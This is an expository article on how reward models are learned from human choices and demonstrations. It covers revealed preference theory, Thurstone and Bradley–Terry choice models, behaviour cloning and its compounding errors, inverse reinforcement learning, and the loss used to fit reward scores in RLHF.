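# Learning Reward Models from Human Choices

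## Choices, preferences and the two ways of learning from them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text, which lets it write a reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers train it on a large collection of existing text, then on records of human choices, which consist of answers people wrote and answers they preferred when they saw two or more. There are two ways to use these records. Behaviour cloning trains the model to produce the answers people produced. Reward modelling fits a score that would explain people's preferences between answers, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Reward modelling and the training that follows it are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

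Both methods depend on an assumption about what we can infer about people from their choices. Economists and psychologists were debating that question long before there were language models to train, and the distinctions they drew make many of the methods' problems easier to see.

### One click, four things

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and two answers appear side by side. He clicks on the shorter one, which says in two sentences that taking it for a few days is probably fine. The other fills the screen, and its third paragraph warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with some blood pressure tablets, harm the kidneys.

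A person's click on one of two answers is a choice. It is an event that a log can record in full: the question, the two answers and which one the person picked.

His preference is distinct from his click. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and several evaluations could fit the same click. He may like short answers to medical questions. He may like this answer because it permits what he already meant to do. Or he may have skimmed both answers, assumed they gave the same advice, and picked the one that was quicker to read. In that case, the click shows very little about what he would have picked had he noticed the warning.

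His welfare here depends largely on his kidneys. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with a person's material conditions, some with a mental state such as happiness, and some with the satisfaction of the person's wishes. Only the last view ties welfare closely to preference, and even its defenders rarely count every wish, because some wishes are misinformed or self-defeating. They usually count what the person would want after calm thought with full information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to infer this from the person's actual preferences.

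The reward is a number computed by a reward model, a network that scores each response to a prompt. It might give the short answer 1.7 and the long one 0.9. Developers fit the model so that preferred responses score higher. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what this one number has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the psychology and culture of the people who compared the answers and the interface they used. If many users click as this man did, the highest-scoring answer to such questions may well be a short one without the warning, even though none of them wanted to miss the warning.

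### Revealed preference

The classic statement of the idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Around 1900, most economists still explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected from them. Nobody could measure that quantity, so Vilfredo Pareto proposed that economists use only the order in which people rank things. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938. He wanted to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On this view, which economists call revealed preference theory, saying that a shopper prefers tea to coffee means only that she takes tea when she could have either.

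Choices can play this role only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y never picks Y and rejects X from another set containing both. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what economists built on this axiom. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version yields everything about consumer demand that economists had previously derived from utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred options. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Economists now routinely take a family of possible utility functions, use observed choices to estimate which one fits best, and use it to predict choices among options that nobody has yet offered. Reward modelling follows the same procedure, with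 a neural network in place of the family of functions and answers in place of goods.

When every set of options has just two members, as in most data for language models, the weak axiom rules out almost nothing. A person can violate it only by judging the same pair twice and choosing differently. For pairs, the requirement that matters is that preferences do not form a cycle, and people can violate it without being obviously foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A person may prefer the first box to the second because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive, the second to the third because of the green ball alone, and the third to the first because of the blue. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, since the first box would have to score higher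 than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first.

### Where choice and preference come apart

The best-known critic of revealed preference is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) objected that choices are different from preferences, and that a theory which admits only choices is, in Lambert's summary, too thin. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells an example from Sen's later work. A guest sees a single apple left on the table and doesn't take it because he does not want to look greedy, but he would have taken one if there had been two. His choices break the weak axiom because the menu changed, even though he wanted the same things throughout, an apple and a reputation for good manners.

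The options on a menu can also give the chooser information. A visitor who would stay for tea may leave when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Similarly, if the man with the sore back also sees a third answer that reads only "Ask a pharmacist first: this can damage your kidneys", he may now choose the long answer over the short one because he has learned that the question was more serious than he thought. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from such cases that, in general, nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

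Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes it harder to infer preferences from them. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly. To infer what she wants from what she did, the observer needs to know what she thought she was eating. Similarly, a person who picks a false answer over a true one may care about truth but not know which answer is true. A later section covers how often annotators make this mistake and how it affects a reward model.

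A third gap lies between what people choose and what is good for them. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, notes that Sen offers two main readings of a preference ranking. It may rank options by how much a person expects to benefit from them, or it may merely represent what the person chooses. The two differ whenever someone acts on what Sen calls a commitment, a reason for acting that does not reduce to one's own welfare. Osmani stresses that such people keep the commitment because they think they ought to, and need not get satisfaction from doing so.

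Commitment is common in the production of training data. Annotators, the people whose written answers or comparisons developers use for training, are often contractors who follow a rule book. In 2022, OpenAI released the rule book for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. It contains pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator who follows such rules may mark as better an answer that he or she would never have wanted to receive. The annotator also doesn't have the user's sore back, so the label is closer to an opinion about which answer is better than to a choice with consequences for the chooser. Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether their labels apply to the people who will use the product.

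Many economists still defend revealed preference, holding that economics does not study mental processes and that a preference is just a pattern in behaviour. Some philosophers have recently argued that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. A pattern in past clicks may be enough to predict which of two answers the next user will click on, in circumstances like those in which the data were collected. But a developer who wants answers that serve the user needs to distinguish the click from the other three things in the ibuprofen example, and the arguments for revealed preference offer no way to infer those things.

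### Choices as noisy measurements

In 1927, eleven years before Samuelson's paper, the psychologist Louis Thurstone found a use for inconsistent judgments. He worked at the University of Chicago on how to rate handwriting specimens, children's drawings, English compositions and similar things on a scale of excellence. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a usual value, and that the person names whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The fluctuations will seldom reverse the verdict if the two usual values are far apart, but will often do so if they are close. The proportion of verdicts that go each way therefore measures how far apart the specimens are, which a single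 verdict cannot do.

Thurstone's approach therefore treats a change of mind, which breaks Samuelson's axiom, as useful evidence. It led to random utility models, in which a person picks the option whose hidden value plus random noise is greatest. One of these, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is the standard tool for turning comparisons into a reward.

Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". He used it to represent judgements and did not claim that it corresponds to anything in the head. He also framed his law for one observer who judges every pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, he had to assume that the group behaves like one fluctuating person. He thought this safe for practical purposes provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. Developers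 of language models depend on that condition much more than he did, because they usually have only one or two judgements of each pair of answers, from whichever annotators were available.

### What the records contain

The fullest record is a demonstration, in which an annotator reads a prompt and writes a response. It captures a complete answer that a person was able and willing to write. It doesn't show which other answers the writer considered and dropped, or which features of the text mattered and which were accidental. It is also limited by the writer's skill. People can often say which of two poems is better when they could have written neither, and Lambert gives this as the basic reason for collecting preferences.

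In a comparison, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the one they prefer. The record shows which response they preferred, but not why, or whether both were excellent or both were bad. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early data used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. It had no midpoint, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to lean one way. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, allows ties. Most developers discard the extra detail before training and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a choice the annotator was very unsure about counts as much as one they were certain of.

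Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, which makes it an efficient way to collect them, but the order does not show how much better the first response is than the second. Users of image generators commonly pick one favourite out of four, which yields only three comparisons because it does not rank the other three.

To rate a response, an annotator scores it by itself, for instance from one to five. Unlike a comparison, a rating can show that a response is bad in absolute terms. But one annotator may give a four to a response that another would give a three. According to Lambert, developers tend to keep ratings as supplementary information and train on comparisons, though some methods learn directly from binary ratings, such as the thumbs up or thumbs down beneath a chatbot's reply.

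Products also log what users do without asking their opinion, such as whether they click on a link, copy the text or regenerate a reply. These records are plentiful and come from people with real questions, but they are the hardest to interpret. A user who regenerates a reply may have found it wrong, or may have liked a poem and wanted another. A user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up.

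Records of choices seldom include the circumstances that influenced them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, draws on research in human-computer interaction which found that the visual display of options influences what people prefer. It adds that preferences keep changing with people's experience. Some "preference data" involve no human choice. For a mathematics problem, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as preferred.

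### From the records to a trained model

Training usually has four stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, continues the same kind of training on demonstrations so that the model learns to respond as the annotators did. Next, developers fit a reward model to comparisons, commonly between responses that the fine-tuned model wrote. In the last stage, optimisation, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from the base policy, which is the model as it was before this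 stage. Some methods merge the last two stages, and where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use the result of that check instead of a learned reward.

The prompt is *x* and a response is *y*. A policy, written π, is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* given prompt *x*. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a single number for response *y* to prompt *x*. In the example, *x* is the question about ibuprofen, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, and the click is evidence that *r*(*x*, *y*₁) should exceed *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

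Behaviour cloning adjusts π directly and needs no account of why people wrote what they wrote. Reward modelling first infers *r* from people's clicks, so the developer needs a theory of how values give rise to clicks, which can then be inverted. People seem to reason about each other in much the same way. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) gives the example of a friend who went to see a comedy. How strongly this suggests that he likes comedies in general depends on what else was showing. Participants in the study sorted a large number of observed decisions by how strongly each one indicated a preference. A model that inverts an account of decision-making fitted their sorting better than one that only combines surface features of the decision, such as how many options the person turned down.

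Any method of learning from choices raises the questions of what it infers and which assumptions the inference needs. It might infer any of several things: a habit of writing, a preference, a forecast of clicks, or something about welfare. The usual justification for a single score is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising the average value of one utility function. The axioms include that the person can rank any two options and never ranks them in a circle. Lambert maintains that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. This need not rule out a single score, since Thurstone's scale tolerates a good deal of inconsistency if it is random. Departures that all push the same way do cause problems, as when hurried readers regularly miss the third paragraph.

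A reward model fitted to the pooled judgements of many annotators gives each answer a single score, even where the annotators disagree. Fitting the model therefore resolves their disagreements by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

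## Behaviour cloning: copying what people do

Behaviour cloning trains the model to predict each demonstration one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose an annotator answered the ibuprofen question with "Ask your pharmacist first". The training program gives the model the question and computes the probability the model assigns to "Ask" as the first token. It then gives the model the question followed by "Ask", computes the probability of "your", and so on to the end of the answer. After each batch of demonstrations, the program adjusts the model to make the annotators' tokens more probable.

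For a response *y* made of *T* tokens, training reduces the loss

−Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the positions *t* = 1 to *T*. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole response, so this sum is just −log π(*y* | *x*). The policy with the lowest total loss is therefore the one under which the annotators' responses would have been most probable. Statisticians call it the maximum likelihood estimate.

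### What the copy contains

With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough network, the policy with the lowest loss gives every response, including the wrong ones, exactly the probability with which annotators write it. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators answer correctly that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, and 30 per cent say that it does. A policy that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A policy that answers correctly nine times in ten has a higher loss, 0.76, because the loss on a demonstration rises steeply as the policy gives it a lower probability, and this policy gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.1. Further cloning would therefore reduce the second policy's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent.

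Real data sets are finite, but the copy improves quickly as they grow. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, apply a standard result on maximum likelihood to this loss. If the network can represent the annotators' way of responding exactly, a measure of the distance between their distribution of responses and the model's shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. A developer can also have the finished model always give its most probable answer, which would remove the 30 per cent of mistakes here but add mistakes on any question that most annotators get wrong.

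### When a habit counts as a preference

To read a preference out of a cloned policy, the developer has to add an assumption about how wanting leads to writing. The usual one is that people produce a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

π(*y* | *x*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) + log *Z*(*x*). The log-probability is then the reward, up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Two answers to the same question are comparable on this scale, but an answer about arthritis and an answer about ibuprofen are not.

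On this reading, the annotators value the correct answer about arthritis more than the mistaken one by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But they may all want to give the correct answer, with 30 per cent not knowing what it is.

The assumption also fails when people agree and are right. Suppose a fifth of annotators answer a question with the single word "No", and the rest give an explanation, phrased in a thousand equally common ways. Each phrasing has a probability of 0.0008, and "No" has a probability of 0.2. The log-probability of "No" is about 5.5 higher than that of any explanation, although four in five annotators chose to explain. A reward for exact strings of text therefore depends on both how much people like an answer and how many ways there are to write it.

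### How small mistakes add up

During training, the model always predicts the next token from text that an annotator wrote, but in use it also continues from its own text. If it writes one token that no annotator would have written, it must continue from text that the demonstrations don't cover, which makes another mistake more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Their analysis covers a task of *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a learner that departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. The chance that the learner has made at least one mistake by step *t* is at most *t*ε, and after a mistake it may incur the full loss on every remaining step. Over the whole task, the learner's expected loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. If the task is ten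 times as long, this limit on the extra loss is a hundred times as large.

The bound would matter little if nothing came near it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. One slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to cancel the first. The expected number of mistakes is *T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives these figures:

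| Length *T* | Expected mistakes if none spread, *T*ε | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what he or she would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains the learner again. They used it to train programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss in performance, the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to *T*. For a language model, this would mean asking annotators to continue responses that the model had begun badly, which takes far more of their time than collecting finished answers once.

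Language models nevertheless write long, coherent answers after ordinary cloning, and Foster and colleagues offer an explanation. Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given, without showing how small that rate becomes when a learner trains on long sequences with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues analyse whole responses instead. The learner and the expert write the same text until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is writing. If the expert always writes the same response to a given prompt, this chance is at most 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/*n*, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the response. If the total reward for a response lies between 0 and *R*, a disagreement can reduce it by at most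 *R*.

This guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent.
- The learner must use the same weights at every position, as language models do. With separate weights for each position, log |Π| grows with the length and the problem returns.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the response is. One overall grade for an answer meets this condition. If every token can earn its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to length, which is still better than with its square.

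The result is weaker for an expert who responds differently on different occasions, as human annotators do. With a single overall grade, length still does not matter, but the bound on the gap shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With a reward for each token, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the length, unless the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward. In general, no method can improve on this by consulting the expert during training.

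In the experiments, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with length when the task was making a simulated figure walk or playing the Atari game Beamrider. It did widen on the one language-like task, which was to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and his co-authors attribute this to the task, since producing longer bracket sequences takes a more complex network. In every case the expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the first of the three conditions held by design, which nobody can arrange for human annotators. When that condition fails, the dependence on length returns under one common measure of the mismatch. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner that cannot match the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and needs to interact with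 its environment to handle them well.

### Cues that accompany the choice

A policy can predict the annotators' responses very well while relying on the wrong feature of the prompt. Suppose annotators add a warning about ibuprofen whenever a user takes blood pressure tablets, and nearly all such users in the demonstrations also mention their doctor. A policy that adds the warning when the prompt mentions a doctor will have almost the same loss as one that adds it when the prompt mentions the tablets. The two policies will behave differently when a user mentions the tablets but not a doctor.

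In a sequence of decisions, the misleading cue can be an effect of the expert's own earlier choice. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. The dashboard's brake light is on whenever the driver is braking, so it predicts his next action better than the road does. A network that learns to brake when the light is on will fit the recordings but fail to start braking for a pedestrian. Hiding the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

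More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. The learner needs cases in which one occurs without the other, such as an expert's correction when the car has failed to brake and the light is off. A language model can have the same problem because its main input, after the first few tokens, is the response so far. Once an annotator has written "Ask your pharmacist", a warning usually follows, and a model can learn to continue a warning well without learning when to begin one.

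### Annotators who know more than the model

An annotator can look things up, remember his home town or draw on training as a nurse, but the record contains only the prompt and the answer. Suppose developers collect answers to questions such as "When did the village hall in this place open?", and the annotators check local records and always reply with a year. The model has seen nothing about most of these villages. Since no annotator ever wrote "I don't know", the demonstrations teach it to state a year confidently. Asked about a new village for which any of fifty years is equally plausible, a perfect clone picks one and is right 2 per cent of the time.

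Unlimited data would not fix this. The clone spreads its probabilities over the fifty years, which is the best it can do given only the prompt. But this uncertainty shows up only as different answers on different occasions, so a user who asks once sees a single definite year. A wrong year can also lead to more errors in the same answer. Somebody had checked the years that appeared in the demonstrations, so the model has learned to treat a year it has already written as a fact, and it may go on to explain which local events led to the opening.

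An annotator can also make the opposite mistake. Writing "I don't know" when the model learned the answer in pretraining teaches the model to withhold it. To avoid both mistakes, the annotator would need to know what the model can already answer, which varies between models and changes with further training. Developers can test a model on a question first and write "I don't know" only where it fails, but then the demonstrations no longer record what people would say.

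### Prompts with many correct answers

Even when annotators never make mistakes, behaviour cloning tackles a harder problem than it needs to. A correct proof can be written in millions of ways, with different methods, wording and punctuation. A user needs only one of them, but the loss trains the model to reproduce how often annotators write each one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what a learner can achieve without trying to match those frequencies. They compare two assumptions. One is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set, as if one could model how particular students write out their solutions. The other is only that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a limited set.

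Maximum likelihood works well under the assumption about habits, for the reasons Foster and his co-authors gave, but it can fail under the assumption about correctness, however many demonstrations there are. In the simplest case there are two answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. One rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first rule is true, every demonstration is 0. The second rule permits a policy that says 0 on the questions seen so far and 1 on all new ones. This policy fits the demonstrations perfectly, so it has the maximum likelihood, but its answers to new questions are all wrong. Other policies share that maximum, and in practice a network would probably settle on always saying 0.

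No such remedy exists in a second case, where the learner considers only policies that choose with equal probability among all the answers a rule accepts. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same correct answer. The true rule accepts that answer and 100 others, while a false rule accepts it and 99 wrong ones. A policy based on the false rule produces the demonstrated answer one time in 100, compared with one time in 101 for the true rule. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and the resulting policy is wrong 99 times in 100.

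Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight on each candidate rule. It answers each question with the response whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight, and then sees a demonstration. It discards every rule that would reject the demonstration, and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but would have rejected the learner's own answer. Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct, but the total weight never increases, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. With *N* rules that start at weight one, the true rule's weight cannot exceed *N*, so the learner makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes. For 1,024 rules, that is at most ten mistakes, while the guarantee for a simple majority vote among the rules not yet discarded is at most 1,023.

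This is so far a theoretical result. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every rule, and a neural network with billions of parameters represents far too many rules for that. Joshi and his co-authors leave open whether a practical version would beat cloning. They also assume that users want a good answer and do not need the distribution of answers that people give. They cite Kalai and others, who argue that reproducing this distribution can make a model less accurate. On questions where people disagree, Joshi and his co-authors would have the model describe the uncertainty in a fuller answer. However, a developer who wants to predict a group's decisions, the subject of a later section, does need the distribution.

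### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work back from behaviour to the reward behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem interested people in robotics because planning programs worked well for walking robots and cross-country vehicles, but somebody had to write down the cost of every kind of terrain. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of lecture notes, describes the alternative as finding a cost function for which the planned behaviour mimics an expert's demonstration.

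Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), found that many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so any demonstration is optimal under it. A reward of one for exactly what the expert did, and zero for anything else, fits just as well but gives no guidance on a new prompt. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that fits and makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a preference for simple rewards. These rules are reasonable, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that the chosen reward is more accurate than the others that fit.

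In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and colleagues instead described each course of action by measurable features, such as the miles of motorway on a driver's route, and required the model's average for each feature to match the expert's. Many distributions of behaviour meet this requirement, so the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out and assumes the least beyond those averages. When each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution gives each course of action a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the same form that allowed a log-probability to serve as a reward.

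A zero reward now implies that the expert behaves completely at random, which the data can refute. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling every reward implies more consistent choices. But the method removes the ambiguity by assuming a particular kind of noise in people's choices. If people make mistakes in some other way, it will still return a definite but wrong reward.

A language model's response is a single choice among strings of text. If the reward can take any value for any string, the best-fitting reward reproduces the annotators' distribution exactly, so inverse reinforcement learning ends up with the same policy as cloning. It can do better only if the reward is constrained so that what is learned from one response carries over to others, or if training on the model's own responses corrects mistakes that don't appear in the demonstrations.

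### Rewards from demonstrations in a language model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, built such a method for language models. They assume that the expert's policy is the base policy reweighted by the reward:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)).

The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for a response to the base policy's, again up to a constant for each prompt. This partly solves the problem of the thousand phrasings, since the base policy already gives each phrasing a low probability.

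Training alternates between two steps. First, the reward model learns to score each demonstration above a response that the current policy generated for the same prompt, as if a person had compared the two and preferred the demonstration. Then the policy learns to score highly on the new reward, with a penalty for straying far from the base policy. As the policy improves, its responses become harder to distinguish from the demonstrations, and the reward model has to rely on subtler differences.

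The first experiment was on summarising text. A model with one billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion. GPT-4 judged the small model's summaries better than the large model's 24 per cent of the time after cloning, and 33 per cent after the alternating procedure. The reward model also became better at predicting which summaries human annotators had preferred, although it had not trained on their comparisons.

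The second experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been trained by cloning, and used demonstrations from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Two rounds raised the model's average on six standard tests from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, an earlier method that also uses only demonstrations but has no separate reward model, scored 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round and 3.29 after two. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the average rose from 55.9 to 69.8 per cent, but the safety score fell from 62.2 to 48.9 per cent, slightly below chance.

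The gains over cloning are real, but they provide little evidence about learning from people, because the demonstrators in both experiments were language models. The large model that wrote the summaries had been trained with RLHF on human comparisons, so its summaries already reflected the preferences that the method was supposed to do without. ChatGPT generated the UltraChat dialogues. Another language model could more plausibly represent these models' behaviour than that of human annotators.

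The way the method builds its pairs also explains how a reward can improve on average but get worse on safety. In the pairs that Zeng and his co-authors used, nobody had looked at the rejected response and judged it worse. The reward model learns whatever separates the demonstrations from the policy's responses, which may be quality but may equally be a habit of phrasing, as with the brake light. If the demonstrations contain few refusals, the reward model has little to learn from about when a refusal is better. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that the rewards in such alternating schemes distinguish the demonstrator from the current policy, and need not be the true reward or even explain the demonstrator's behaviour. They think it may be impossible to recover a good reward model from demonstrations without some other kind of feedback.

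## Reward modelling: fitting a score that explains comparisons

Reward modelling uses annotators' comparisons to fit a score for every response. Annotators need to recognise the better of two responses, rather than write good ones as they do for cloning. Fitting the scores requires a rule for how likely an annotator is to pick one response over another given the two scores, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

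### From scores to choices

Like Thurstone's, it is a random utility model. An annotator picks *y* over *y*′ if *r*(*y*) + ε is greater than *r*(*y*′) + ε′, where *r*(*y*) is how much she values *y*, and ε and ε′ are noise. The formulas omit the prompt because it is the same for both responses. How often she picks *y* depends on the distribution of the noise.

The Bradley–Terry model follows if each ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below *t* is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Write *a* for exp(*r*(*y*)) and *b* for exp(*r*(*y*′)). The perceived value of *y*′ is below *t* with probability exp(−*b*e⁻ᵗ), and the perceived value of *y* has probability density *a*e⁻ᵗ exp(−*a*e⁻ᵗ) at *t*. The product of the two covers the case in which *y* comes out at *t* and *y*′ comes out lower. Integrating it over all *t*, with *s* = e⁻ᵗ, gives

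P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = ∫₀^∞ *a* exp(−(*a* + *b*)*s*) d*s* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Dividing top and bottom by *a* gives

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)))) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. The short answer about ibuprofen scored 1.7 and the other scored 0.9, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the short one σ(0.8), or 69 per cent, of the time. Chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points, which means odds of ten to one, equals a score gap of 2.3.

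If the noise is Gaussian instead, the difference between two draws is also Gaussian, and the probability becomes Φ((*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))/(*s*√2)), where *s* is now the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model. With suitable scaling, its curve differs from the Bradley–Terry curve by no more than about one percentage point, so developers lose little by using Bradley–Terry, which has the simpler formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case and does not assume a fixed shape for the noise. Its network gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale, so it can spread the probability over several ratings when the response's quality is uncertain.

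Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction. Adding ten to the scores of both answers about ibuprofen leaves the prediction unchanged, and the number added could differ for every prompt. A score of 1.7 on its own therefore does not show whether an answer is good. Multiplying the scores does change the prediction, because the noise sets the unit of measurement. If an annotator values responses at *u*(*y*) and chooses with sharpness η, the probability of choosing *y* over *y*′ is σ(η(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′))). The fitted score is the product η*u*, so a wide gap may come from a strong preference or from a careful annotator.

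### Fitting the scores

Let *y*₊ be the response the annotator picked and *y*₋ the one she rejected. The loss for that comparison is

−log σ(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)).

As in cloning, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the person did, so the scores with the lowest total loss are the maximum likelihood estimate. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ) with respect to *r*(*y*₊) and 1 − σ with respect to *r*(*y*₋), where σ is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice.

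Suppose the chosen response already scores 0.5 more than the other. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.62, so the loss is 0.47 and the push on each score is 0.38. Other gaps give these figures:

| Gap in favour of the chosen response | Probability of the choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
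| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The push is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the model more strongly favours the rejected response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, incorrectly describes it as largest when the scores are similar. If an annotator clicks on the wrong response by accident, the push is therefore strongest on a model that had ranked the pair correctly and with confidence.

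Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, guarded against this by assuming that annotators answer at random one time in ten. They reasoned that people make some errors however obvious the better option is, whereas the plain formula makes errors vanishingly rare as the gap in scores grows. Under their assumption, the predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ, which never falls below 5 per cent. If the chosen response scores 5 less than the other, the push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.11.

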